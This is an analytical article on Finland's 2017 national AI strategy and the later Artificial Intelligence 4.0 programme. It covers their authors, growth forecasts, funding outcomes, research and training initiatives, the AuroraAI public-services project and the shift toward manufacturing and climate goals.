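# Finland's 2017 artificial intelligence strategy and the Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme

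## Why Finland wrote an AI strategy in 2017 and what it argued

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) was one of the first national strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe. Its steering group of business leaders, researchers and officials recommended eight "key actions" to make Finland a leading country in applying AI. The strategy was part of the ministry's Artificial Intelligence Programme, which ran from May 2017 to spring 2019. A second programme, Artificial Intelligence 4.0 (AI 4.0), followed in November 2020 with the narrower aim of digitalising small and medium-sized manufacturers.

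Finland wrote the strategy mainly to promote economic growth. The French treasury (Direction générale du Trésor) noted in a briefing that Finnish authorities often cited AI's economic potential and wanted new advanced industries after Nokia had lost market share. The steering group started from the textbook view that an economy grows through more capital, more labour or higher productivity. Because Finland's home market was so small, the group expected no large increase in capital or labour, so growth would have to come from technology and the ability to apply it. Yet Finland had been cutting its spending on research, development and innovation, and the group believed that the public cuts had contributed to a fall in private investment.

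### Authors, dates and the claim to be first

On 18 May 2017 Mika Lintilä, the Minister of Economic Affairs, appointed Pekka Ala-Pietilä to head the steering group. Ala-Pietilä was a former president of Nokia who then chaired the packaging company Huhtamäki, as Computer Weekly reported in *Finnish government backs national AI development strategy*. Six of the ten members came from companies or investment, two from research, two from government, and none from trade unions or citizens' organisations.

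In his decision appointing the group, Lintilä had already set the goal of making Finland the best country in the world at applying AI. The group therefore didn't have to weigh applying AI against inventing it, and instead supplied reasons for the minister's choice and measures to carry it out.

Three sub-groups did much of the work. Mika Vehviläinen of Cargotec, which makes cargo-handling equipment, chaired the one on expertise and innovation, Kimmo Alkio of the IT company Tieto chaired the one on data and platforms, and Osmo Soininvaara chaired the one on work and society. In all, 64 experts took part, and 72 attended an open workshop. The public could comment through an online consultation of seven questions, which closed on 22 September 2017 with 46 answers. The ministry judged the answers to be of high quality, but answers from 46 self-selected respondents are weak evidence of what Finns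 in general thought.

The Finnish report came out on 23 October 2017 at an event in Finlandia Hall in Helsinki. The English edition is dated 18 December 2017, which is why sources give both months for the strategy. The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) correctly dates it to October.

Finland's strategy was one of the first national AI strategies in the EU, but it is harder to establish that it was the very first. Finnish officials have often made only the weaker claim. Finland Toolbox's *Artificial Intelligence from Finland*, an official promotional text, uses the phrase "one of the world's first", and the programme's final report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), lists Finland among the first countries to start such a programme. The steering group described a French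 initiative with named ministers responsible for research and for innovation, and it wrote that the member states had differing AI strategies. Finland comes first only if one counts single published national plans and excludes arrangements like the French one. Even then, the October document was a set of proposals that the group called an interim report, and the government had not adopted it as a decision.

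### Applying AI, and leaving most of the inventing to others

The steering group declined to define AI precisely. It used the term for devices, software and systems that learn and make decisions in nearly the way people do, which lets them act sensibly in a given task. According to an appendix, such systems differ in their capacity to learn, the range of tasks they can handle, and how much of a problem they can work out without help.

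The group applied the definition even more loosely than it was worded. It cited the software robots that handled internal finances at Palkeet, the state's financial services centre, as an example of AI already used in government, but did not show that these robots learned anything. A respondent to the consultation had written that fixed code that mimics a human is not AI, and had asked for clearer terms. The group published the comment but kept its definition, which is so broad that almost any digital project can count as progress in AI.

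The group cited McKinsey figures that put the United States' share of the world's AI investment in 2016 at about 66% and China's at 17%. In the United States, companies led the development of AI, using the data that Apple, Google and Facebook collected from their users, and public funders of research and defence supported them. In China, the central government led, and in July 2017 it published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Finland's resources were "marginal" by comparison. The group concluded that most inventions would happen elsewhere and that Finland needed to be good at using them.

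Finland's exporters gave it a base for using AI. Finnish makers of forestry machines, mining machines and cargo-handling equipment led the world in their niches. Most had begun to sell services along with the machines, and servicing had given them large stores of data for training AI. The public sector also had unusually good data, especially on health, and the population was well educated and comfortable with technology. *Tuottoa ja tehokkuutta Suomeen tekoälyllä* (2017), a policy brief from the state technical research centre VTT, had recommended using AI in Finland's strong fields. VTT's managing director sat on the steering group.

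Finland lacked platform companies, meaning firms such as Google that run a digital marketplace or service and gather data from everyone who uses it. The 2017 strategy estimated that about 350 Finnish companies applied AI, and that three-quarters of them built on an outside platform such as Microsoft's, IBM's or Google's. As a substitute, the group proposed the "ecosystem", a term used throughout the Finnish reports for a group of companies, research bodies and public agencies that develop products or share data together. These partners would pool the kinds of data, expertise and customers that a large platform company holds by itself. The state could help to start an ecosystem through Tekes, the agency that funded company innovation and became part of Business Finland in January 2018.

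Finland's other weakness was that it had spread its money over small separate projects. In the group's words, it was "unintentionally underperforming". It had only a handful of truly global companies and no equivalent of Germany's *Mittelstand*, the layer of mid-sized exporters, and foreign experts and investment went elsewhere.

The group's table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats is somewhat inconsistent. The group listed "seamless" cooperation between companies and researchers as a strength, but slow commercialisation of research as a threat. It credited Finland with a broad consensus on the need for large and fast changes, then warned that the country lacked the courage for large reforms. The claims in each pair may both be true in different parts of the economy, but the group gave no evidence to show which matters more.

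The choice of comparison countries is a more serious weakness. The group gave separate accounts of the United States, China, France, Germany and Japan, all far larger than Finland. Nearly every reason it offered for applying AI (a small market, limited money, good education) also fits Sweden or the Netherlands. These reasons explain why a small country should concentrate on using AI, but do much less to explain why Finland would lead. The national research institutes VTT, RISE and TNO later compared the three small countries in *Comparison of AI policies and programmes in Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden* (2023).

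Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether Finland should build AI platforms or only apply them. One assumed that Finland could not compete with large American and Chinese companies in building platforms and should find inventive uses for them in forestry, biotechnology and health care. Another complained that a country which only applied AI products would have no platform capability of its own, and called for one or two new software universities and a strategy unit under the Prime Minister's Office. A third saw the greatest risk in letting Google, IBM and Microsoft get hold of nationally vital data. The strategy partly addressed these concerns. The group wrote that applying AI was not enough and that Finland also had to produce world-class research, and it proposed a team of experts directly under the Prime Minister. It offered no comparable answer to dependence on foreign platforms,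 but its open questions included whether a few monopolies would end up owning the technology.

### The growth forecasts

The economic case relied on two consultancy studies. The first was by the consulting firm Accenture, with Frontier Economics. The steering group reported that this study ranked Finland second, after the United States, among 11 developed countries for the growth AI could bring, and that growth in the Finnish economy could double by 2030.

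The original study, Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, modelled 12 economies and used 2035 as its year of comparison. The strategy dates the study to 2017, but Accenture (2016) announced it on 28 September 2016. Finland does come second, with annual growth of about 4.1% in 2035 if the economy absorbs AI, against about 2.1% without it. The doubling therefore applies to the annual growth rate, and it comes five years later than the steering group wrote. The strategy's 2030 date looks like a slip, since official promotion has since used 2035, as did Pekka Sivonen, a member of the data sub-group, in a talk ten days after the strategy's publication, *Finland and artificial intelligence in the era of the platform economy* (2017).

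The model behind the ranking matters more than the slip. Economists usually treat a new technology as something that makes existing capital and labour more productive. Purdy and Daugherty instead treated AI as a new factor of production, a mixture of capital and labour that can do workers' tasks and improve with experience. In their full model, AI adds about $8.3 trillion to US output in 2035, but only about $0.9 trillion if it works as earlier technologies did, so roughly nine-tenths of the gain comes from this modelling choice.

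Three further assumptions bear on Finland:

- Employment stays constant in the long run. The model therefore cannot address the fear of job losses, which the steering group itself called its most important open question.
- Companies achieve half of the automation that is technically possible. Purdy and Daugherty call this reasonable for the period and offer no measurement.
- Each country's gain depends on its "national absorptive capacity", an index of digital infrastructure, regulation and investment in which the United States is the benchmark.

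Because the model used that index, Finland's high rank partly reflects the fact that it was already a well-equipped digital economy. The rank is not evidence that a national strategy would produce the growth. The programme's headline forecast also used estimates of which tasks machines could take over, which drew on work by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. In 2018 a working group of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment reported that later studies had found such estimates probably too high.

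The second forecast, from McKinsey, another consulting firm, set out two scenarios for Finland up to 2030. If Finland fell behind and used AI mainly to make existing operations more efficient, GDP would grow by 0.8% a year and net employment would fall by 0.5%. If it adopted AI actively and used it to create new business, GDP per person would grow by 3% a year and net employment would be up to 5% higher.

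Over the 13 years from 2017 to 2030, total GDP growth of 0.8% a year compounds to about 11% (1.008¹³ ≈ 1.109), and growth in GDP per person of 3% a year compounds to about 47% (1.03¹³ ≈ 1.469). These figures are not directly comparable because the second excludes population growth. If the population grew by 0.3% a year, for example, 3% growth per person would mean total growth of about 3.3% a year, or about 53% by 2030. The employment figures are not directly comparable either, because "up to 5%" is a ceiling and 0.5% is a point estimate.

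The two scenarios also differ in both speed and purpose. In one, Finland adopts AI slowly and focuses on efficiency, while in the other it adopts AI actively and focuses on new business. Neither scenario covers a country that adopts AI quickly but only to cut costs, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from speed and how much from purpose. McKinsey's Finnish figures came from an unpublished country appendix, according to a footnote in the strategy, so outsiders could not check the method.

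The two studies differ widely on Finland's baseline growth. McKinsey's growth rate for a Finland that lags in AI is 0.8%, less than half the 2.1% that Accenture expected with no AI effect at all. The studies cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is easy to miss when both appear in one summary. The steering group presented the numbers as potential that depended on investment and adaptation, and conceded that forecasting technology is thankless work. The figures give some support to the direction of the policy but are not a sound basis for a target.

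### The 2018 report on work, skills and ethics

In October 2017 the group had left the effects on jobs, and all of ethics, for later. Its preliminary view was that technology does not determine its own effects, because ethics, social resistance, institutions, law and cost all shape how people use it. But the group argued that a small country could not restrict AI on its own to protect particular jobs without huge economic losses.

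Soininvaara's sub-group took up these questions in *Tekoälyajan työ* ("Work in the age of artificial intelligence"), a report edited by Koski and Husso (2018). The ministry published it in Finnish on 20 June 2018 and in English that September. Its four chapters cover growth, the labour market, skills and ethics. The recommendations needed the support of only a majority of the group.

Soininvaara cited McKinsey's estimate that AI would destroy about 15% of Finnish jobs by 2030 and its view that Finland should prepare to retrain a million people. Soininvaara thought Finnish jobs had disappeared faster in earlier decades, but workers then had mostly moved from unproductive work to better-paid jobs, while many who lost their occupation to AI might have to accept lower pay.

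Other estimates in the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's English edition range widely. A 2014 analysis that rated whole occupations, as Frey and Osborne had, found a third of Finnish employment under threat. A 2016 study for the OECD, based on the tasks within each job, put the figure at less than 7%. The sub-group cautiously concluded that few occupations would disappear but the content of many would change.

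The labour market chapter's advice on innovation policy is in tension with the 2017 strategy, which made speeding up the adoption of AI one of its eight key actions. Following the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the chapter warned that a free market automates more than is good for welfare, because companies ignore the costs that fall on others. Public money should therefore go to research and innovation that create new tasks for people, and should not aim to speed up automation. The two positions are compatible if "adoption" means new products and services, as McKinsey's better scenario assumed, but the strategy did not make support for companies depend on that distinction.

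The central proposal on skills was to give every person of working age an account or voucher to spend on training of their choice. The state, employers and employees would share the cost, and entrepreneurs would have the same rights. The sub-group also wanted to extend compulsory education to the secondary level. It preferred to protect workers through social security and training, and rely less on rules that tie them to existing jobs.

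The ethics chapter discussed what a "good artificial intelligence society" would be. Its three authors observed that earlier reports had named transparency, responsibility and broad social benefit as values without specifying what these required of anyone. They began with transparency at work, arguing that employees should know what data an employer collects and why, and what the algorithms that make or support decisions are meant to achieve. People should also be able to trace the data and the grounds behind a decision. They held public bodies to a stricter standard because their decisions often concern citizens' legal rights and duties.

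*Suomen tekoälyohjelman 2017–2019 eettiset ulottuvuudet*, a later review by the political scientist Siina Raskulla of the ethical dimensions of the programme's reports, quotes the programme's motto, "AI is the new electricity". The motto reflects how widely the steering group expected AI to spread, but it leaves out what Finns wanted to use AI for, the question the ethics authors had put first.

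## The key actions, their funding and what became of them

The 2017 strategy contained eight key actions. In spring 2019, as its term ended along with that of Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's government, the steering group reported on them and added three more, on work, ethics and security. In shortened form, the eleven are:

1. Make companies more competitive through AI.
2. Use data in every sector.
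3. Make AI quicker and easier to adopt.
4. Secure top-level expertise and attract leading experts.
5. Decide and invest boldly.
6. Offer the best public services in the world.
7. Set up new forms of cooperation.
8. Make Finland a trendsetter in the age of AI.
9. Prepare for AI to change the nature of work (added in 2019).
10. Steer AI in a trustworthy, human-centred direction (added in 2019).
11. Prepare for security challenges (added in 2019).

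For most of the original eight key actions, the strategy named the responsible bodies but set no measurable target, which makes success hard to judge. The steering group said that its list of "actions taken" in the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's final report covered both the programme's initiatives and work that others were doing independently, and it didn't consistently separate the two. For example, the investments it described included the €175 million that an American venture capital firm had put into RELEX Solutions, a Helsinki software company. The list is therefore useful for understanding Finnish AI in 2018 and early 2019, but it is weak evidence of what the programme caused.

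### The money requested and the money granted

The largest request in the 2017 strategy published by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment was for a permanent €100 million rise in innovation funding from 2019. The money would go to applying AI in different sectors and to company-led ecosystems. The steering group wanted another €100 million from 2020, alongside a reform of business subsidies. Together the two rises would have added €200 million a year.

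The group mentioned neither rise when it listed investments in 2019. It described time-limited programmes and one-off grants, and conceded that Finnish investments were fragmented and hard to combine into anything long-term. Some were tiny, such as the €3,000 to €5,000 that the Prime Minister's Office gave to each of 21 pilot projects. The group now advised the next government to strengthen existing funding channels "if necessary".

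The main new source of money was AI Business, a programme that Business Finland launched in January 2018. Business Finland could allocate €100 million over four years. It could also lend €60 million in the first two years to "Growth Engines", platform companies that each aimed to generate more than €1 billion in business, exports or investment in Finland. Five companies won these loans. In 2018 AI Business provided €34 million to 115 projects, which made it the agency's biggest programme.

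Johannesson, Knudsen and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Finland's Digital Future*, evaluated AI Business for Business Finland. They counted 309 projects, including those of a smaller campaign that preceded it in 2017. They put total funding at €132.8 million, against an initial estimate of €165 million. Loans to companies made up €56.2 million of this. Annual funding peaked at €55.5 million in 2019, then fell to €21.5 million in 2020 and €17.1 million in 2021. The end of the two-year loan authority may explain part of the drop. The evaluators attributed the underspending to the pandemic and a shortage of staff. AI Business had no steering group of its own, and its head ran it alone from March to August 2020.

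The strategy had called for supporting companies of all sizes and in many sectors, but the funding was fairly concentrated. Software and consulting firms made up 44% of the 216 funded organisations. Of the 309 projects, 236 were in two regions, Uusimaa (around Helsinki) and Pirkanmaa (around Tampere). A third of the recipients were large organisations, although Business Finland expected the strongest effects among smaller ones.

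Exports by the small and medium-sized companies in funded projects rose from €176 million in 2016 to €457 million in 2020, and their staff grew from 3,087 to 6,457. Neither increase is good evidence that the funding worked. The data include companies that didn't exist in 2016, and Johannesson and colleagues warned that the number of companies might differ between years. There was no comparison with similar companies that received no funding. Only 18 of 204 recipients answered the evaluators' survey, and half of those said they would have done the work anyway, with a different focus or a smaller budget.

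The evaluators nevertheless concluded that AI Business had largely met its two goals of expanding Finland's digital services abroad and creating more high-value jobs by 2025. That seems generous, because they relied on the survey, interviews and project documents. They had chosen not to request company-level data on exports and staff because they thought it was too early for significant effects. The programme's head also told them that foreign buyers were acquiring successful Finnish AI companies at an early stage, which makes it harder to keep the jobs in Finland. Business Finland later ran a separate campaign on generative AI from May 2024 to June 2026, which Sorsa and Neffling (2026) reviewed for the agency in *Over 250 AI projects in two years*.

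Vake, a state development company that held shares in firms such as the postal service Posti, had the most ambitious plan. It was due to start operating in 2019 with AI as its first theme, and was prepared to invest up to €100 million a year if it found suitable projects. But in October 2020 the government decided to turn it into a climate fund, Ilmastorahasto. According to Bioeconomy.fi's *Ilmastorahasto Oy to promote low-carbon economy and digitalisation* (2020), the company then had about €70 million available. The government proposed €300 million of new capital for the fund, which would focus on climate change and low-carbon industry. AI was no longer the leading theme, though AI projects could still qualify because digitalisation stayed in the fund's remit.

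The Climate Fund didn't last either. A later government stopped its new investments and began to wind it down, as the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment announced. The transfer of its remaining assets to Tesi, the state investment company, was completed on 31 May 2025, according to Borenius (2025), a law firm that advised on the restructuring.

| Source of money | Requested, authorised or planned | Outcome |
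|---|---|---|
| Permanent rises in innovation funding | €100 million a year from 2019, and another €100 million a year from 2020 | Neither rise appears among the investments listed in 2019 |
| AI Business | €100 million over four years, plus €60 million in loans | €132.8 million in grants and loans, including small sums after 2021 |
| Vake | Up to €100 million a year for AI | Became a climate fund in December 2020 |

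### Company ecosystems and the AI accelerator

The strategy had warned that nobody could create an ecosystem by command. The programme therefore worked with company-led groups, and admitted 15 from fields such as health care, energy, manufacturing and logistics. One was developing autonomous shipping. People from more than 100 organisations took part. The programme offered them expert advice, contacts and help with funding applications, and brought them together to compare problems.

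The participants found that the obstacles to using AI were much the same in every field: getting usable data, training the systems and making them reliable. According to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's final report, they valued the exchange. However, the steering group gave no figures for resulting products, sales or productivity. The group had sought out companies already making progress with AI, so their experience may not apply to the many that had barely started.

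The health service measured public hospitals' performance by patient work, so the time staff spent helping to develop AI tools did not count. Procurement law could also require a hospital to put a jointly developed tool out to tender. A hospital that had not secured rights to the tool might have to buy a product it had helped to create. The steering group recommended a review of procurement law.

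The accelerator was set up because Finnish organisations were running many small AI trials but had trouble turning them into systems for everyday use. In 2017 the steering group had imagined a shared laboratory where ten to fifteen companies would supply anonymised data and money, and two or three universities would supply research skills. A neutral body such as CSC, the Finnish IT centre for science, would host the data and computing. The group wanted the laboratory to open in early 2018.

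Finland's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator started in August 2018 in a different form. Technology Industries of Finland, an industry federation, ran it. Organisations with related needs joined a six-month "batch", in which each worked on its own application in three-week sprints alongside start-ups, researchers and other suppliers. The organisers counted on peer support and peer pressure to keep the projects moving.

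The first batch began in October 2018 and worked on Finnish speech recognition and speech production. The participants were the telecoms operator Elisa, the media company Alma Media, the retailer S Group and four technology suppliers. One company wanted to offer voice-operated customer service outside office hours, another wanted to let customers buy services by speaking, and a third wanted to give its employees speech-recognition tools. Two more batches followed in March 2019. One aimed to build a recommendation system whose workings users could see and influence. The other aimed to build a system that would check purchase contracts against an organisation's own terms and redraft them.

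The steering group wrote its final report before the accelerator's first batch had presented its products, so it could not show that the method got AI into production. It also admitted that the accelerator, which had only three user companies in its first batch, could not meet the needs of the whole business sector alone.

Everyone else could use a free online self-assessment, based on an "AI index" with four levels. At the lowest, a company was aware of AI's potential, and at the highest, AI was part of its identity. To test the index, the designers chose nine companies known to be well advanced, including Nokia, Kone and Wärtsilä. The accelerator's accompanying survey found that technology was seldom the main obstacle. Organisations more often lacked specialists or an understanding of what AI could do for their business.

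### FCAI and Elements of AI

Key action 4 of the strategy called for an international AI research hub that would include a virtual university. Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT set up the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), which started work at the beginning of 2019. The Academy of Finland awarded it €8.3 million of "flagship" funding for 2019 to 2022, or about €2.1 million a year.

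The steering group called this grant "far from sufficient" for international competition. It treated the grant as seed money and expected FCAI's total funding, including contributions from its host institutions and partners, to reach €250 million over eight years. (The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's text reads "EUR 250", evidently missing the word "million".) On that estimate, the grant would cover only about 3% of the total, and FCAI's size would depend mostly on its hosts and partners.

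The group also reported that the Academy had granted €17.8 million for AI research in 2018. This total covers any project whose keywords or abstract included a term such as "machine learning" or "neural network", so it mixes research on AI with research that uses AI for something else. It also doesn't show how much of the money was new.

FCAI's research suited the strategy's emphasis on industry. The most successful AI methods of the time needed huge amounts of data, which consumer platforms had but makers of specialised machines often lacked. The steering group considered Finnish researchers among the world's best at methods that learn from small amounts of data, and named FCAI as an example. It hoped Finnish manufacturers would be the first customers for such methods and that exports would follow. FCAI outlasted the programme. It worked with AI Business on EU policy, and its ethics board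 was still holding public events in November 2023.

Elements of AI was the programme's most visible success with the public. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor created this free online course on the basics of AI for people without a technical background. More than 100,000 people took it within a few months. English and Swedish versions and a continuation course followed, and the university planned a course on ethics for spring 2019. The steering group didn't report how many people finished the course or used what they had learned, so the figure is better evidence of public interest in AI than of how many people gained skills in it.

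Training for people who needed AI in their jobs was slower to develop. The strategy promised a Master of Artificial Intelligence degree that people could complete while working. In 2019 universities of applied sciences were still promoting the concept, and the steering group found that degree programmes in fields that would apply AI did not cover it well enough.

### Health data and the end of AuroraAI

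Finland's public registers were one of the strengths the strategy relied on, but public bodies could not freely share the data in them. During the programme, the government brought to Parliament a law on the secondary use of health and social data, which dealt with part of this problem. Secondary use means using records for a purpose other than the one for which an authority collected them, such as research or product development. Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, drew up a model in which a licensing authority and a service operator would stand between the bodies that hold the data and the researchers, companies and officials who want to use them.

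In a trial, the city of Espoo, near Helsinki, and the IT company Tieto combined records on 520,000 people who had used the city's services between 2002 and 2016, covering more than 37 million customer contacts. They encrypted names, addresses and identity codes. They then built a model that used 280 factors to predict whether a person would become a client of child protection services within five years. The steering group called the results encouraging, but gave no accuracy figure and did not discuss what a wrong prediction might mean for a family.

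Services that use a named person's data faced another legal obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people move their data from one organisation to another, but only if the first organisation processes it on the basis of consent or a contract. Public authorities mostly process data because a law requires it, so this right usually does not apply to the data they hold, and in many cases the person's consent is not enough to allow a transfer. Finland had passed a special law for its national register of education records so that people could consent to sharing their records. The steering group thought it impossible to pass such a law for every useful register, and proposed a restricted test environment, or "sandbox", in which volunteers could share their data while officials worked out general rules.

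AuroraAI, the programme's main project for public services, needed this kind of sharing. It began in the 2017 strategy as the "Aurora assistant", a national network of customer service robots. Every public body would have its own robot, and the robots would pass customers on to one another. The network was modelled on a system the Finnish Immigration Service used to answer telephone calls in several languages.

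The Ministry of Finance took over and expanded the idea. It ran a preliminary study between September 2018 and February 2019, for which the government provided €1 million in 2018. The study organised services around "life events" and drew on three pilots: moving to a place of study, getting established in working life, and the wellbeing of parents and children when family relationships change. The project team built a first trial version of the network and drew up a plan for 2019 to 2023. The ministry's *Implementation of the national AuroraAI programme* says the aim was for AI to help citizens and companies use services at the right time and in an ethically sustainable way.

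The plans went well beyond customer service. FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023), by the technology researcher Santeri Räisänen, describes designs for a "digital twin", a model of each citizen built from personal data. The system would use this model to suggest life choices and public or commercial services to match. Project documents described the network as ready for use at the end of 2022. In October 2023, it was announced that the network would go offline at the end of the year.

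By then the working AuroraAI system was an add-on to Zekki, a website where young people answer ten questions about their wellbeing. In some larger municipalities, it added a recommendation to those that social workers had compiled. It only ever recommended outreach youth work, whatever the user had answered.

At a panel discussion in November 2023, an audience member asked what AuroraAI had cost and achieved. The Ministry of Finance's representative replied that the technology had cost €10 million and that the results were available online. Niko Ruostetsaari, a senior specialist at that ministry, described the project as an experiment whose main results were findings about the law on government use of data in the EU. This is a small return, partly because the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's final report had already described the law on sharing and combining personal data as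 "very challenging" in early 2019, before the project's main phase began.

The panel also disagreed about the larger aims. Aaro Tupasela, a sociologist, asked whether the more ordinary improvements needed AI, since agencies could achieve many of them by rethinking how they share information. He also thought the state should be very careful about nudging people towards "good" choices. Ruostetsaari dismissed such worries as a "dystopian fantasy" based on early plans rather than the technology the project had built. Both points have some force, because the finished system was far too limited to steer anyone's life, but the plans had been official. Räisänen observed that there was still no official and generally accepted description of what AuroraAI was and did, and argued that without one nobody could properly hold the administration to account.

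### Ethics and security

In spring 2018 the programme set up an ethics sub-group led by Meeri Haataja of the company Saidot. It wanted companies to stop seeing ethics as a brake on innovation, and in October 2018 it challenged them to write their own ethical principles for AI. Sixty-six companies and other organisations accepted. A little over three months later, all those that answered a follow-up survey had begun writing principles, as they had committed to do when they joined. The steering group did not report how many had answered or whether any had changed a product.

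The sub-group also wanted a national council on the ethics of technology and a ministry clearly responsible for assessing the effects of AI. It expected companies to regulate themselves, with industry associations supervising their members. AI Business later funded a more practical project, AIGA, in which the Finnish Tax Administration, two universities and several companies, including Saidot, studied how organisations can govern and audit automated decisions.

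Finland probably had more influence on AI ethics through the EU. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who led the steering group, also chaired the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

On security, the steering group distinguished between people using AI to do harm, people attacking AI systems, and AI systems making mistakes. It called for new tools to test and audit AI, but most of the measures it listed concerned digital security in general. The largest was Business Finland's Digital Trust programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023 and, by Johannesson and colleagues' count, put €50.6 million into 119 projects.

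## The Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme: goals, measures and money

On 13 November 2020 Lintilä appointed a new steering group, chaired by Jussi Herlin of the lift maker Kone, to speed up the use of AI and other digital technology, especially in small and medium-sized manufacturers. The group described its task in its first interim report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment of Finland's *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (2021). The group built on the 2017 strategy, which had aimed to make Finland a leader in applying AI across the whole economy, but concentrated on manufacturing. It expected AI to matter most when combined with other technologies, such as fast wireless networks and 3D printing, in what it called the "fourth industrial revolution". The "4.0" recalls *Industrie 4.0*, a German programme for digital manufacturing. Many European countries had followed it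 with their own programmes, but Finland had not.

### The case for a second programme

Civil servants began preparing AI 4.0 in autumn 2019, about six months after the first programme ended and before the pandemic. Finnish society was highly digital, but its companies were less so. For two years Finland had ranked first in the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI), thanks especially to its skills, internet connections and online public services. In the Digibarometer, a comparison of 22 countries by the research institute ETLA, Finland came second overall in 2020 but only seventh for companies, down three places. As a share of GDP, Finland's investment in information technology in 2017 was about half that of Sweden or the Netherlands. The group noted that this figure may leave out some spending, because companies that rent software record the cost as a service charge.

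Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) were furthest behind. About 78% of large companies used software to plan and track their operations as a whole, compared with 33% of SMEs. Among SMEs, 84% did not work with any university or research institute. Of the SMEs raising outside finance, 8% planned to spend it on information technology and 44% on other machines, equipment or buildings.

The group used these findings to decide whom to help. In most surveys, about a tenth of Finnish companies stood out as digital pioneers. The group called them the "first digital decile" and wanted to bring the next tenth, the "second decile", up to their level. A typical manufacturer in the second decile was a subcontractor to a pioneer. It had automated its production line but done much less to digitalise its dealings with customers. The first interim report sums up the outlook of such companies as "everything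 that can be digitalised has already been digitalised".

The evidence for this picture was thin. The preparatory team interviewed five companies that it presumed to be in the first decile, four that it presumed to be in the second, and three intermediary organisations. Because the team had sorted the companies in advance, the differences it found partly reflect its own choices. The interviews may show what holds some small manufacturers back, but they are not evidence that the second decile is a distinct group.

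### How recovery and climate policy changed the plan

By April 2021, when the steering group published its first interim report in Finnish, the programme had gained a climate purpose. The European Green Deal had committed the EU to climate neutrality by 2050 and changed its industrial policy to match. After the pandemic struck, the EU created a recovery fund focused strongly on green and digital investment. Prime Minister Sanna Marin's government wanted Finland to be carbon neutral by 2035. The group presented AI 4.0 as part of Finland's recovery and aimed for the country to be a "sustainable winner in the twin transition" by 2030, meaning the digital and green transitions pursued together.

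In April 2021 the climate objective was the last of four. In December the group titled its second interim report *Suomesta voittaja kaksoisiirtymässä* ("Finland as a winner in the twin transition"; Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2021). By then, 28 of the group's 86 proposed actions came under the climate objective.

The group linked climate policy to exports through the "carbon handprint", the emissions that customers avoid by using a company's products. If a company emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide making its machines, and its customers emit 5,000 tonnes less than they would have with other machines, its footprint is 1,000 tonnes and its handprint is 5,000. The idea suits Finland, which exports industrial equipment, because it treats other countries' climate targets as a source of demand for Finnish products. In their own low-carbon roadmaps, Finnish industries estimated the export potential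 at tens of billions.

The handprint is much harder to measure than the footprint because it depends on an assumption about what customers would otherwise have bought. A company can enlarge its handprint by choosing a more polluting alternative for comparison. The December report called for tools to calculate the handprint to be developed faster. It also acknowledged that AI uses a lot of energy, and that heavy use could at worst speed up climate change.

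As the plan widened, AI became less prominent in it. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published the group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme*, in Finnish in October 2022 and in English that December. The report names six key technologies: wireless networks, AI, microelectronics and photonics, quantum technology, space technology and smart manufacturing. None of its eleven measures has "artificial intelligence" in its title, though AI appears in the details, for example in proposals on robotics, training and EU appointments. Most of the plan would fit equally well in a general industrial strategy.

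The programme had good reason to include basic digitalisation, which has to come before AI because a machine shop that keeps few digital records has little data for an AI system to use. But as the programme widened, it became harder to tell what it would do for AI in particular. Its breadth also left the plan poorly prepared for generative AI, which the group had not mentioned. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the date on the English edition.

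### Objectives and measures

The final report has four objectives:

- "Nature smart" companies, which benefit the economy, society and the environment, use digital technology to bring Finland gains in all three by 2035.
- Finland strengthens its leadership in AI by investing in key technologies.
- More of its industrial SMEs reach top positions in global rankings of digital progress.
- Finland gains influence over the EU's strategies for AI, data and industry.

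The group arranged its eleven measures under three development priorities.

| Priority | Measure | Bodies expected to act |
|---|---|---|
| Research and investment | 1. Build lasting clusters of research and industry | Universities, research funders, ministries |
| | 2. Write a national RDI agenda for key technologies | The ministry |
| | 3. Direct more public funding to products with a carbon handprint | Business Finland |
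| | 4. Help companies use high-performance computing | Business Finland and CSC |
| Industrial SMEs | 5. Set up digital agents, peer groups and a development forum | The ministry and its agencies |
| | 6. Launch an "Industry 5.0" programme for productivity and sustainability | Business Finland |
| | 7. Prepare a growth programme for the data economy | Business Finland or another body |
| | 8. Develop short courses and certificates on the twin transition | The state service centre for continuous learning, or another body |
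| International position | 9. Strengthen companies' role in EU decisions and projects | Ministries and Business Finland |
| | 10. Take a larger part in transatlantic talks on technology and trade | The ministry, companies and research organisations |
| | 11. Sell low-carbon solutions abroad | Companies, industry federations, VTT and the ministry |

The final report left out several firmer proposals from December 2021. The sub-groups had wanted a broad tax deduction for RDI, vouchers with which SMEs could commission student theses, and placements for doctoral researchers in small manufacturers. The group also weakened other proposals. In April 2021 it aimed for Finland to host one of the first institutes of ELLIS, a European network of AI research laboratories, with the institute built around FCAI. In the final report it asked Finland only to "consider" this, "resources permitting".

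### How the main measures would work

Digital agents are people who would visit industrial SMEs, review each company's needs in digital skills and investment, and direct it to suitable services. The group believed that many small companies did not know what help existed or whom to ask. In the December 2021 version, agents would also assess each company's digital maturity with VTT's tools and point out ways to cut environmental harm. Officials would learn from the visits what was holding companies back. A pilot began in autumn 2022 under WORK2030, a separate programme, and the ministry was to build on it. The group did not say how many agents Finland needed or how many companies each should visit.

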